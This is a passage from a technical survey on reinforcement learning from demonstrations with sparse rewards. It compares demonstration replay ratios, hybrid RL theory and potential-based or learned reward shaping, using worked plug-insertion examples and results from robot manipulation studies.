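In states far from any demonstration, an ordinary cloned network's output is arbitrary, so this penalty could keep the agent close to bad actions. XQCfD's policy network is designed to spread its choices over a wide range of actions in such states, so the penalty there encourages exploration instead of imitation.

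Palenicek and colleagues tested XQCfD against RLPD and other methods on 11 sparse-reward manipulation tasks from three benchmarks, and report the best results so far on all three. XQCfD keeps RLPD's symmetric sampling but uses fewer updates per step and a single critic instead of a group. It stabilises the critic with other forms of normalisation and, like SODA, sorts Q-values into fixed bins.

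## How much demonstration data to replay, and for how long

RLPD fills half of every batch with prior data, Nair and colleagues' stacking agent used 11%, and R2D3 did best with a demonstration ratio of 1/256. All three learned tasks with sparse rewards, so no single share is correct. The right share depends on the number and quality of the demonstrations and on whether the agent has started to succeed on its own.

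### How often each transition comes up

Suppose the 100 plug demonstrations, which contain about 2,500 transitions, fill half of every batch of 256. Each update then draws 128 demonstration transitions, so the agent replays each transition about once every 20 updates. Over 100,000 steps, it replays each one about 5,120 times with one update per step, or about 102,400 times with RLPD's 20 updates per step.

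The agent's own transitions fill the other 128 places in each batch, and their number keeps growing. After n steps, each one is sampled 128/n times per update on average. The table gives the expected number of replays by step 100,000 under different rules, with one update per step.

| Rule | Each demonstration transition | The agent's transition from step 10,000 | The agent's transition from step 50,000 |
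|---|---|---|---|
| One shared buffer, uniform sampling | 950 | 540 | 170 |
| Demonstration ratio of 1/256 | 40 | 590 | 180 |
| Equal split | 5,120 | 290 | 90 |
| Equal split until step 20,000, then no demonstrations | 1,020 | 500 | 180 |

Only 100 of the demonstration transitions have a reward. A batch split equally between demonstration and agent data contains about five of them, while at a demonstration ratio of 1/256, one appears every 25 batches.

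The size of the dataset matters as much as the share, because the same 50% can mean very heavy reuse of each transition or hardly any. If the prior data contained a million transitions instead of 2,500, an equal split would replay each one only 13 times.

### Four rules and how they go wrong

Each rule for setting the share of demonstration data assumes something different about the demonstrations. Some of the warning signs below come from experiments, and others follow from how the updates work.

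| Rule | Assumption about the demonstrations | Sign of too little demonstration data | Sign of too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority sets the share | A large TD error marks something worth learning, not noise | Demonstrations become rare in the batches before the first success | A few unpredictable transitions keep coming back |
| Small fixed share | They show a way to the reward but cover few situations | The agent's return stays at zero | The agent succeeds only in situations like the recorded ones |
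| Equal share | They remain useful after the agent becomes competent | Learning is slow and varies between runs | Early progress stalls |
| Share falls as the agent succeeds | They lead to the reward but are worse than what the agent can eventually do | Success collapses after the share falls | Success keeps rising, but slowly |

With DQfD's priority bonus, the share of demonstration data in each batch depends on how training goes, so an engineer has to log it to notice drift. A fixed share is easier to check but can't respond to the agent's progress.

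An unstable learning curve can have causes other than the share of demonstration data. *Mixing Human Demonstrations with Self-Exploration in Experience Replay for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein and Cosgun, 2021) compared shares of 0%, 50% and 100% on a simulated navigation task. The agent with the equal mixture did worst, and its success rate fluctuated most. The human steered with keys that were either on or off, while the agent could choose any value in between, and Klein and Cosgun suggest that this mismatch may explain the result. They also used a dense reward based on distance, so the experiment is weak evidence against equal sampling.

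### The theory of hybrid reinforcement learning

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Hybrid RL* that an agent can learn efficiently from a mixture of recorded and new transitions. Their algorithm, Hy-Q, has no imitation loss or exploration bonus. In each round, the agent takes the actions it rates highest and adds the resulting transitions to its data. It then refits its Q-values to all the recorded and new transitions, working backwards from the last step of the task.

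The proof explains why the agent needs both sources. Let Vᵉ be the value of a good policy, such as the demonstrator's, and Vᵗ the true value of the agent's policy in round t. Let fᵗ be the agent's highest Q-value estimate at the start of the task. The agent's shortfall splits into two parts:

$$V^e - V^t = \left(V^e - f^t\right) + \left(f^t - V^t\right)$$

The first part is large when the agent underestimates what the good policy could achieve, and the recorded data keeps it small. The second part is large when the agent overestimates its own policy, and the agent's own data keeps it small.

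In the plug task, suppose the demonstrator always succeeds, so Vᵉ is 1 (the theory doesn't discount rewards). The agent always fails, but it estimates a value of 0.9 because it overrates twisting the plug. Its shortfall of 1 consists of 0.1 from underestimating the demonstrator's value and 0.9 from overestimating its own. Trying the twist corrects the overestimate. But if the agent trained only on its failures, its estimate would fall to 0 and the whole shortfall would come from underestimating the demonstrator's value. Replaying the demonstrations raises the estimate again.

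This argument works only if the recordings cover what the good policy does. Song and colleagues measure coverage with a transfer coefficient, which they set to zero if the following ratio is negative:

$$C_\pi = \max_f \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{d_h^\pi}\left[\mathcal{T}f_{h+1} - f_h\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\nu_h}\left[\left(\mathcal{T}f_{h+1} - f_h\right)^2\right]}}$$

Here f is any Q-function the agent could learn, and 𝒯f is the target that the Bellman equation gives for it, so 𝒯f − f is how far an estimate falls below its target. The numerator averages this difference over the states the good policy visits and the actions it takes there, and the denominator measures the difference's typical size in the recordings.

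For a one-step example, suppose the good policy always lowers the plug, and the agent underestimates the value of lowering by 0.4 and makes no other errors. If a quarter of the recorded transitions show lowering, the denominator is √(0.25 × 0.4²) = 0.2, and the ratio is 2. If only 1% show it, the ratio is 10. If none do, the agent can't detect the error from the recordings, and C has no finite value.

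With probability at least 1 − δ, the total shortfall over T rounds is at most of the order of

$$\max(C_\pi, 1)\, V_{\max} \sqrt{d H^2 T \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}$$

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in the task, V_max is the highest possible total reward, d measures the task's complexity, and |𝓕| is the number of Q-functions the agent can choose from. The average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Increasing C from 2 to 10 means that the agent needs 25 times as much data for the same guarantee.

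The guarantee assumes that every recorded transition has a reward label, because the agent fits its estimates to the reward plus the value of the next state. It also assumes that the set of Q-functions the agent can represent contains the correct one and the Bellman target for every Q-function in the set. A neural network may not satisfy this second assumption.

The proof uses at least as many recorded transitions as new ones, so that new data doesn't crowd out the recordings as it accumulates. In practice, Song and colleagues draw a fixed, substantial number of recorded transitions for every update. This supports something like RLPD's equal split, but the theorem doesn't show that an equal split is best.

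The theory requires the data to have good coverage, but the data need not all come from an expert. Song and colleagues tested this on Montezuma's Revenge with 100,000 recorded transitions, in one case half from an expert and half from random play. Behaviour cloning failed on that mixture. Hy-Q learned nearly ten times as fast as Random Network Distillation, an exploration method designed for the game. DQfD got worse as the quality of the data fell, as one would expect from its margin loss.

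### Choosing which recordings to replay

An agent can keep an equal split and still be selective about which transitions it draws. A3RL, the method that Liu and colleagues built on RLPD, gives each recorded transition the priority

$$p(s,a) = w(s,a)\, \exp\left(\xi\, \underline{A}(s,a)\right)$$

A separate network estimates the weight w, which is higher for states and actions that are common in the agent's own data relative to the recordings. A̲ is a cautious estimate of how much better the action is than the agent's usual choice, calculated as the average estimate of ten critics minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The constant ξ sets how strongly A̲ affects the priority. The agent's own transitions use the same priority formula without w.

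With ξ = 5, three recorded moves might compare as follows:

| Recorded move | w | Cautious advantage | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and better than the agent's choice | 1.5 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| Familiar but worse | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| Better but unfamiliar | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.27 |

The last row could be a problem when the reward is sparse. If the agent has never reached the socket, the recorded push that earns the reward is unfamiliar and may get a low priority. A3RL partly avoids this by running ordinary RLPD for the first quarter of training, which also gives the critics and the weighting network time to become more accurate.

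Liu and colleagues trained each agent for 250,000 steps, with ten runs per task. In one example, after the switch from ordinary RLPD, the agent narrowed its sampling from the equivalent of about a million recorded transitions to about 50,000. A3RL outperformed RLPD on every task in the main comparison, especially those with a robot hand. It also learned from a much smaller dataset on which RLPD failed. In separate tests, removing either w or the advantage from the priority hurt performance.

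The size of the gain is uncertain because both methods used two-layer networks. Ball and colleagues recommend three layers for the robot-hand tasks, so RLPD may have done worse than it could have.

### Dropping the demonstrations after the first successes

In *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL*, Schuck, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) tested when to stop replaying demonstrations. They trained a four-legged robot with an arm to reach a location, push a box, set a tyre upright and roll it, and a humanoid robot to push a box. The demonstrations came from a planner that tries many action sequences in simulation and keeps the best. It produced about a million transitions an hour, and the full dataset for each task had four million.

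The reward was −1 for every step until the robot reached the goal, 0 at the goal and −200 for a crash. Apart from the crash penalty, it gave no information about progress. The planner used a dense cost function, but the researchers could tune it in minutes because they didn't have to train an agent after each change.

Half of the transitions in the replay buffer came from the planner until the agent succeeded in 10% of its attempts. After that, the agent trained only on its own experience. It reached success rates of 98% to 100% on the four-legged robot's tasks in simulation and succeeded in 37 of 40 trials on the real robot. On every task, it finished faster than the planner. Agents trained without the planner's data learned nothing on the complex tasks.

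Schuck and colleagues then varied the planner's share and when they removed its data, with five runs for each setting. The share made little difference on three of the four tasks, probably because the agent dropped the data so early. On the fourth task, rolling the tyre, training failed when the share was below 50%. With shares above 50%, progress was steadier, even after the data was removed. The researchers suggest that the extra data improved the critic's estimates around successful states.

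Keeping the demonstration data too long slowed learning on every task except reaching a location. All the agents quickly reached a success rate of 10% to 20%, but those that kept the data then improved much more slowly. In box pushing, some agents dropped the data at 50% success and immediately began to improve quickly again. In the two tyre tasks, agents set to drop the data at a success rate of 50% or more didn't finish learning within the allotted steps.

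These results may depend on the planner. It can choose different actions in situations that look the same to the agent, which makes its data hard to learn from. In one test, the recordings mixed several ways of moving the tyre, such as kicking it and pushing it with the robot's shoulder. The agent failed completely, even though the planner succeeded slightly more often in these recordings than in those with a single style.

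The 10% threshold may not suit a physical robot either. In large parallel simulations, a 10% success rate means the buffer already holds many successes, but in 20 attempts on one robot it means two successes, which could be luck.

### Starting without the recordings

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, went further and discarded the recordings before practice began. They first trained a policy and a critic on the recordings alone.

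Existing algorithms performed poorly when the old data was discarded at the start of practice. On a simulated kitchen task, two pre-trained agents immediately fell to almost 0% success and never recovered. A third recovered but barely improved on its pre-trained level. The critic's TD error grew on the old data but stayed small on the new data, so measuring it only on the new data would have missed the problem.

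Zhou and colleagues trace this to how the critic learned from the recordings. Some of these algorithms assign low values to actions that the recordings don't contain, to prevent overestimates. Once practice begins, the agent takes such actions, and their low values enter the TD targets. In the plug example with γ = 0.9, suppose the agent aligns the plug slightly differently from the demonstrator, and the critic assigns this a value of 0.2 instead of 0.81. The target for carrying the plug drops from 0.73 to 0.18, and later updates pass the error back to the lift. The policy may lose its skill before the critic recovers.

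Their method, WSRL (Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning), first runs the pre-trained policy for 5,000 steps without updating it. The agent then trains on these transitions and its later experience, using soft actor-critic with ten critics, layer normalisation and four updates per step. From the warm-up data, the critic learns what happens in the states the policy actually visits. Using this data worked better than putting 5,000 of the original recorded transitions in the buffer, or keeping all of them.

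WSRL also learned faster than RLPD in simulation. On a real peg-insertion task, the pre-trained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, and WSRL raised this to 20 of 20 after 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. SERL, a robot-learning system based on RLPD, had no successes after 50 minutes, even though its buffer started with the recordings used for pre-training. But SERL had no pre-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the data. The recordings were about 17,000 transitions of mixed quality from an earlier reinforcement-learning run, not human demonstrations.

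Keeping and discarding demonstrations can both work because the agent's own successes eventually replace them and also cover the states its current policy visits. This happens sooner in WSRL because the pre-trained policy is already fairly competent when online training begins. Keeping the demonstrations protects an agent that succeeds only occasionally, but they take up space in each batch that could go to more relevant experience.

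### Expert traces in on-policy learners

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an on-policy method, so when it replays another policy's actions, it needs to correct for the ratio of each action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that chose it. Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal (2026) omit this correction in *Match or Replay*. Their agent replays its own past successes as if the current policy had just produced them, with a replay probability of 30% on most of their sparse-reward mazes. They acknowledge that this causes some bias but found that training remained stable. The correction may still be needed for expert data, which probably differs more from the agent's current behaviour.

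*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) introduces LUFFY, which adds a stronger model's solutions to the training of a language model whose reward depends only on the outcome. The model normally writes a group of answers to each question and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average, so it learns nothing if they all fail. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduces LUFFY with one expert solution and seven of the model's own answers in each group. If only the expert's solution is correct, its reward is 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If six of the model's answers are also correct, this falls to 0.4, so the expert's influence shrinks as the model improves. Weighting the expert's text by the probability ratio u gives very little weight to words the model would rarely choose, which may be the ones it most needs to learn, so LUFFY replaces u with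 u/(u + 0.1) (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). This makes the learning signal about eight times as strong at a ratio of 0.01, and cuts it to a tenth at 0.9. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the mismatch between the expert's data and the model's own behavior. It shows the model a list of expert actions only when all its unaided attempts fail, and uses as few of those actions as the model needs to succeed.

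## Shaping rewards built from demonstrations, compared with replay

Demonstration replay changes the data the agent trains on but not the reward. Researchers can instead use the demonstrations to build a shaping reward that scores each step of the agent's own attempts. The shaping rewards in this section are built from recorded demonstrations, unlike the hand-shaped insertion reward that Vecerik and colleagues tested, which relied on an engineer's knowledge of the socket.

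### Why potential-based shaping keeps the best policy

An extra reward can easily change the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave each state s a potential, Φ(s), and paid the agent only for changes in it:

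$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the task's discount factor. They proved that adding this reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. No other kind of added reward does this in every environment.

The proof is short because the potentials cancel. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

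Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For an attempt of N steps with an ordinary return of G, the shaped return is therefore

$$G_\Phi = G + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't change which policy is best, but the final potential can, because the agent's actions determine where the attempt ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards for the last step from a state with zero potential are 900 and 109, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no reward.

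Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, including when it runs out of time, removes the problem. If time runs out while the plug is hovering at the socket opening, the shaping reward on the last step has to cancel all the potential the agent gained by getting there.

### A potential equal to the true value

Ng and colleagues suggested using the true value of each state as its potential. In the five-move plug example with γ = 0.9, the position before aligning is worth 0.81 and the position after it is worth 0.9. The agent's choices in the first position then score as follows:

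| Action | Value of the next position | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Align the plug | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 |
| Stand still | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
| Move back one step | 0.729 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154 |
| Drop the plug for good | 0 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |

At every position, the correct move scores 0 and every other move scores less. This includes the last position, where the success reward of 1 cancels the position's potential of 1. The agent can therefore tell whether a move was right by comparing the scores for a single step, without waiting for the end of the attempt.

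A critic trained on replayed demonstrations can provide the same comparison without a shaping reward. Suppose it has learned values of 0.81 and 0.9 for the two positions. If the agent stands still in the first position, the TD target for standing still is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is 0.081 below the estimate for aligning, the same gap as in the table. The learned values therefore have the same effect as an ideal shaping reward along the demonstrated path, but elsewhere they depend on how the critic's network generalizes.

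*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that calculating this ideal potential requires the solution to the task. The returns from a successful demonstration, which SODA uses as training targets, provide part of that solution.

Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the agent's initial Q-values. Agents that started with every Q-value at 1 or at −1 hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps, while one that started at 0 learned quickly. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than the correct one, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. Starting at −1 can make the first action tried look better than the untried ones, since even standing still gets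 a target of −0.081 − 0.9 = −0.981, so the agent may keep repeating that action.

The formula can also penalise real progress. When potentials are positive, a step that raises the potential by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ gets a negative score. In a 200-step task where the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, each step adds 0.005, so steps score below zero from about halfway. Standing still would score even lower, but the agent has to try it to learn that. To correct this, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential of all non-terminal states by a constant, chosen to match the initial Q-values. The shift can distort the score for the last step, so it is less suitable for tasks with short attempts.

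### Shaping and initial Q-values

The initial Q-values matter because potential-based shaping is, in a table, just another way of setting them. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners. One starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. Let Δ be the total change in a Q-value since the start. If Δ has been the same for both learners so far, the second learner's TD error is

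$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\left[Q_0(s',a') + \Phi(s') + \Delta(s',a')\right] - Q_0(s,a) - \Phi(s) - \Delta(s,a)$$

Φ(s′) is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum. The potentials then add up to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the first learner's shaping reward. The two learners therefore have equal errors, so their next updates are equal too. By induction, their updates remain equal for as long as they receive the same transitions.

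The two learners' Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that depends only on the differences between actions' Q-values, such as ε-greedy, therefore gives both learners the same probability of choosing each action. For small tasks where the Q-values are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial Q-values instead of shaping the reward.

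The result also implies that a badly chosen potential can have the same effect as starting the Q-values too low. In tasks with a goal, the learner may then take exponentially long to reach the goal for the first time, even though the potential never changes which policy is best.

The equivalence is weaker with neural networks. A network's starting values can't be set separately for each state, and training on one state changes the values of others, so an initial preference can fade before the agent has used it. A shaping reward doesn't fade in this way because it is added to every new transition. Demonstration replay falls between the two, since the network learns values from the recordings and is trained on them again in later batches. Wiewiora also suggested that shaping might help when the learner's network can't represent the potential function.

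The equivalence also fails if the potential changes during training, although Müller and Kudenko note that the best policy stays the same. It requires identical experience as well, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions unrealistically strict.

### Similarity to demonstrated states

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built a potential directly from recorded states and actions. For each action the agent might take, they find the most similar state in which the demonstrator took the same action:

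$$\Phi(s,a) = \max_{(s_d,\,a)} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(s-s_d)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-s_d)\right)$$

The potential is 1 in a demonstrated state and falls towards 0 with distance from it. It is 0 for an action the demonstrator never took. The matrix Σ sets how far each demonstration's influence reaches. With Σ set to 0.2 times the identity matrix, as in the pole-balancing task, a state 0.5 away from a demonstrated one, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a potential of 0.54.

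They tested this on balancing a pole on a cart and on a version of Super Mario Bros., with ten demonstrations of each kind and ten trials per demonstration. Each agent received only one demonstration. In the pole task, the shaped agent learned near-optimal policies from demonstrations orders of magnitude shorter than those needed by HAT, an earlier method that first trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions. HAT did better with the longest demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps. Five per cent of the demonstrated moves were random, and the classifier smoothed these out, while the potential rewarded them as much as the other moves.

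In Mario, the demonstrators ranged from a weak agent averaging 962 points to a near-optimal one averaging 2,619. With every demonstrator, the agents that used the potential did at least as well as the others. However, they used it only to set the initial Q-values, because adding the shaping reward made the results worse. The experiment therefore supports using demonstrations to initialize Q-values, but it is not evidence for using them to shape rewards.

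*Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015) compared this potential with one based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The similarity potential sped up learning, but the inferred reward could be more resilient to bad demonstrations.

A potential that depends on the action needs an extra correction. Brys and colleagues state that such a potential preserves the order of policies, as a state potential does. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, explain why this isn't automatic. With shaping, the learned value of an action is its true value minus Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions. Suppose aligning the plug is worth 0.81 and has a potential of 0.5 because the demonstrator did it, while waiting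 is worth 0.729 and has a potential of 0. The shaped values are 0.31 and 0.729, so an agent that picks the higher one will wait. To choose correctly, it has to add the potential back before comparing the actions.

### Potentials from a generative model

Wu and colleagues wanted a potential for robot tasks with continuous actions and many state variables, where simple distances between states mean less. They train a generative model on the recorded states and actions, then use it to rate how typical of the demonstrator each action is. One version uses a normalising flow, a network that estimates the probability density p(s, a), and sets

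$$\Phi(s,a) = c \log\left(p(s,a) + \epsilon\right)$$

where c sets the strength and ε prevents the logarithm from running off to minus infinity. The other version uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake samples and a second, the discriminator, scores how real each sample looks. The potential is c times the discriminator's score. In both versions, the model stays fixed once the agent starts to practise, and the actor maximises Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which includes the correction.

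The paper tests the flow and GAN versions on simulated peg insertion and pick-and-place, with a reward of 0 for success and −1 at every other step. TD3, the base algorithm, never found the goal without demonstrations. With five random seeds per method, the flow version learned both tasks, while the GAN version succeeded on four of the five seeds. The paper describes the demonstrations as few and near-optimal but doesn't give their number.

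A second test used deliberately poor demonstrations, which lifted the peg much too high before inserting it. Both shaped agents still found the best policy. An agent with a BC loss failed when that loss dominated, but did much better with the reward weighted a hundred times more heavily, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this agent reached the best policy. The test supports the claim that shaping tolerates bad demonstrations better than a constant BC loss does. It did not include a Q-filter or an agent that used the demonstrations only for replay.

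Wu and colleagues also object to permanent replay, because they say it assumes the demonstrations are optimal. This objection applies to DQfD's margin loss, but it is weak against replay with ordinary TD updates, which use the outcome of each recorded action whether or not the action was optimal. DDPGfD kept its demonstrations permanently and still became faster than the demonstrator.

### Discriminators and progress scores

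Other methods add a score to the task reward without the potential-based form. In Policy Optimization from Demonstration (POfD), which Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, introduced, a discriminator keeps learning to tell the agent's actions from the demonstrator's. The agent trains on

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda \log D(s,a)$$

where D is the estimated probability that the action came from the agent. If λ is 0.1, an action that the discriminator attributes to the agent with 90% confidence earns a bonus of 0.01, and one with only a 10% chance of being the agent's earns 0.23. The demonstrations need no reward labels, and the method works with on-policy learners.

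Kang and colleagues prove that matching the demonstrator helps as long as the demonstrator's actions are better than the current policy's by some margin. They don't prove that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, and in general it doesn't. Even when the agent imitates perfectly and D is 0.5 everywhere, the bonus is 0.07 per step, which adds up to 6.9 over an endless attempt with γ = 0.99. If success gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, the agent could do better by never finishing. This problem doesn't show up in most of their test tasks, which reward staying upright or moving forward, so longer attempts are better anyway.

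More recent methods often train a model to estimate from camera images how much of the task the robot has completed. *RARM* (2026) needs a single reference demonstration and gates its progress reward by the model's confidence. *DenseReward* (2026) adds a progress score to the success reward and scales it by the maximum length of an attempt, so that the accumulated scores can't far exceed the reward for finishing. The resulting policies did as well as or better than those trained with the success reward alone.

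*AtomicRL* (2026) reports that, on long simulated manipulation tasks and with its own training method, rewards for completing subtasks worked better than such a score at every step. The denser score helped while the policy rarely succeeded, but later it may have led the policy to pursue small local gains instead of finishing the task. The method therefore gradually reduces the shaping reward's weight during training. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) avoids this conflict by using its learned score as a potential. On real robots, it learns from a few demonstrations and adds the potential-based reward to a reward of 1 for success.

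| Extra reward | Example | Does it keep the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential over states | *Beyond Pixels* | Yes, if the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends |
| Potential over states and actions | Wu and colleagues | Only if the agent adds the potential back when choosing actions |
| Discriminator bonus | Kang and colleagues | No guarantee |
| Progress score added directly | *DenseReward* | No guarantee |
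| Shaping reward with a falling weight | *AtomicRL* | No guarantee until the weight reaches zero |

The guarantees apply to the optimal policy. Shaping may still change the policy an agent learns if training stops early or its network can't represent the optimal policy.

### Replay and shaping on the same tasks

Kang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, testing POfD against DQfD on two tasks with discrete actions and against DDPGfD on six with continuous actions, with five runs per method. Most of the tasks normally have dense rewards, which the researchers made sparse, for example by giving a reward of 1 each time a walking robot had covered a set distance. Each agent received one imperfect demonstration, except in Reacher, where it received 15. The scores below use the original dense rewards, except for Reacher. The paper describes the replay agents' results and plots their learning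 curves but doesn't give their final scores.

| Task | Demonstration | POfD | Replay agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 49 | 500 | Did not explore enough to learn |
| Mountain Car | −165 | −98 | Did not explore enough to learn |
| Hopper | 794 | 3,652 | Settled near the demonstration |
| Walker | 1,701 | 7,687 | Settled near the demonstration |
| Double pendulum | 520 | 9,116 | Settled near the demonstration |
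| HalfCheetah | 1,828 | 4,771 | Settled below the demonstration |
| Humanoid | 2,800 | 9,823 | Never reached the demonstration's level |
| Reacher | 0.73 | 0.86 | Failed |

POfD also matched or beat an agent trained on the original dense rewards in every task. The gap between POfD and replay is large, but shaping may not explain all of it. POfD uses TRPO, an on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, while DDPGfD builds on the much less stable DDPG. The replay agents also lacked later safeguards such as RLPD's layer normalisation. A fairer test would use the same learning algorithm for both shaping and replay.

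The Cart Pole result has a simpler explanation if the pole had to stay up for 200 steps to earn the reward, a figure the paper gives as an example. The demonstrator dropped it after 49, so the recording would have contained no reward for TD updates to propagate. POfD could still use the recording, because 49 steps of competent balancing are worth imitating. In Mountain Car, the demonstrator did reach the goal, so the failure of replay there is better evidence against it.

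Kang and colleagues argue that replay in general makes poor use of a few demonstrations. They rewrite DQfD's loss on the demonstrations as a penalty for visiting each state and action more or less often than the demonstrator, weighted by the square of the reward. With a sparse reward, this penalty would be zero everywhere except at the goal. But their derivation treats a Q-value as if it depended only on the reward for that step, and ignores the later rewards that TD updates carry back. DDPGfD learned to insert a clip from a single demonstration with one rewarded transition, which would be hard to explain if the argument were right.

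Other studies compare shaping with methods other than replay. Brys and colleagues compared it with HAT, and Wu and colleagues compared it with agents that had a BC loss or no demonstrations. *GenFlowRL* (2025) tests a reward learned from demonstrations against a plain sparse reward, a curiosity bonus and two other learned rewards. The sparse-reward agent was competitive on easy tasks, such as closing a door, but struggled on harder ones, such as assembly. That agent had no demonstrations, so the result doesn't show whether replaying them would have closed the gap.

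The most informative studies give every agent the same demonstrations and vary only the reward. A tuned distance reward improved DDPGfD only a little, but a learned potential more than doubled the success rate of Event2Reward's agents. These results are compatible because the first measures how good the policies became in simulation, while the second measures how much real robots learned in a short time.

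*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) uses a similar design for a sequence of four insertions. All its reported agents start from the same policy and share the same demonstrations, resets and human interventions. Even the sparse-reward agent gets a reward after each insertion, because a pilot agent rewarded only for completing all four didn't learn. The sparse-reward agent also gets 300 practice episodes, compared with 200 for the agents with shaping, and each agent has only 20 test trials. Small samples and unequal practice are common in real-robot comparisons because they are so expensive to run.

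### What each method needs and risks

| | Demonstration replay | Shaping from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated actions | Needed, in a form the agent could have issued | Not needed for potentials over states or progress scores |
| Reward labels | Needed on every transition | Not needed |
| Away from demonstrated states | The critic guesses until the agent has tried the actions | The score applies everywhere but may be flat or wrong |
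| Poor demonstrations | TD updates learn their real results, but an imitation loss copies their mistakes | A state potential can only slow learning, but other bonuses can reward mistakes |
| Optimising the wrong thing | No new objective | A risk unless the reward is potential-based |

Sparse rewards make it easier to label demonstrations for replay. Someone who knows that a recording ended in success can label its last transition 1 and the rest 0. Missing actions are harder to fill in. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) builds its potential from video, which can't go into a replay buffer as it is because it doesn't record actions.

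The case for shaping is strongest when the agent leaves the demonstrated path. For example, Luo and colleagues' agent needed human help to lift out a plug that had slipped down outside the socket, and replaying clean insertions doesn't show how to recover from there. A potential that increased with height along the socket wall would have rewarded the first upward movement. But the potential has to be accurate in situations that the demonstrations don't contain. The similarity potential of Brys and colleagues would be close to zero all around the stuck plug, so it would give almost no reward for moving up.

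Replay has the advantage that a recorded transition shows what happened, while a model's score is a prediction that can be wrong. If a progress model gives a plug resting beside the socket the same score as an inserted one, adding that score directly to the reward encourages the agent to leave the plug there. A potential-based score won't change the best policy, but it can still direct early exploration toward the wrong states. Replay needs no second model, and once the critic has learned the values of the recorded transitions, it provides much of the step-by-step guidance that a good potential would.

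An agent can use both shaping rewards and demonstration replay, as Event2Reward's agents did. The replayed demonstrations then need the shaping reward too, or the critic will learn from two different reward functions in the same states. The agent can calculate the shaping reward once and store it if the potential is fixed, but a discriminator that keeps training makes stored scores out of date, so the agent has to recalculate them each time it draws a transition.

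## Learning when the success reward is removed or replaced

Replay and shaping normally keep the success reward. But some tasks have no automatic test for success, and many recordings have no reward labels. What an agent can still learn depends on which rewards are missing and whether the method also copies the demonstrator's actions.

### When every reward is zero

Suppose every stored transition has a reward of zero, including the last step of each successful demonstration. The Bellman equation then becomes

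$$Q(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The only solution to this equation sets every Q-value to 0. If M is the largest absolute Q-value, each Q-value is γ times an average of values no larger than M in magnitude, so M can't exceed γM. Since γ is below 1, M must be 0. This argument doesn't depend on the demonstrated states and actions, so a hundred perfect plug insertions lead to the same Q-values as a hundred failures.

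DDPGfD and RLPD learn from demonstrations only through the critic, so they can't learn from them when the success reward is removed. An untrained critic's arbitrary value estimates may determine what the agent tries first, but training moves them all towards 0. Longer returns and priority bonuses don't help, because there is no reward to propagate to earlier states.

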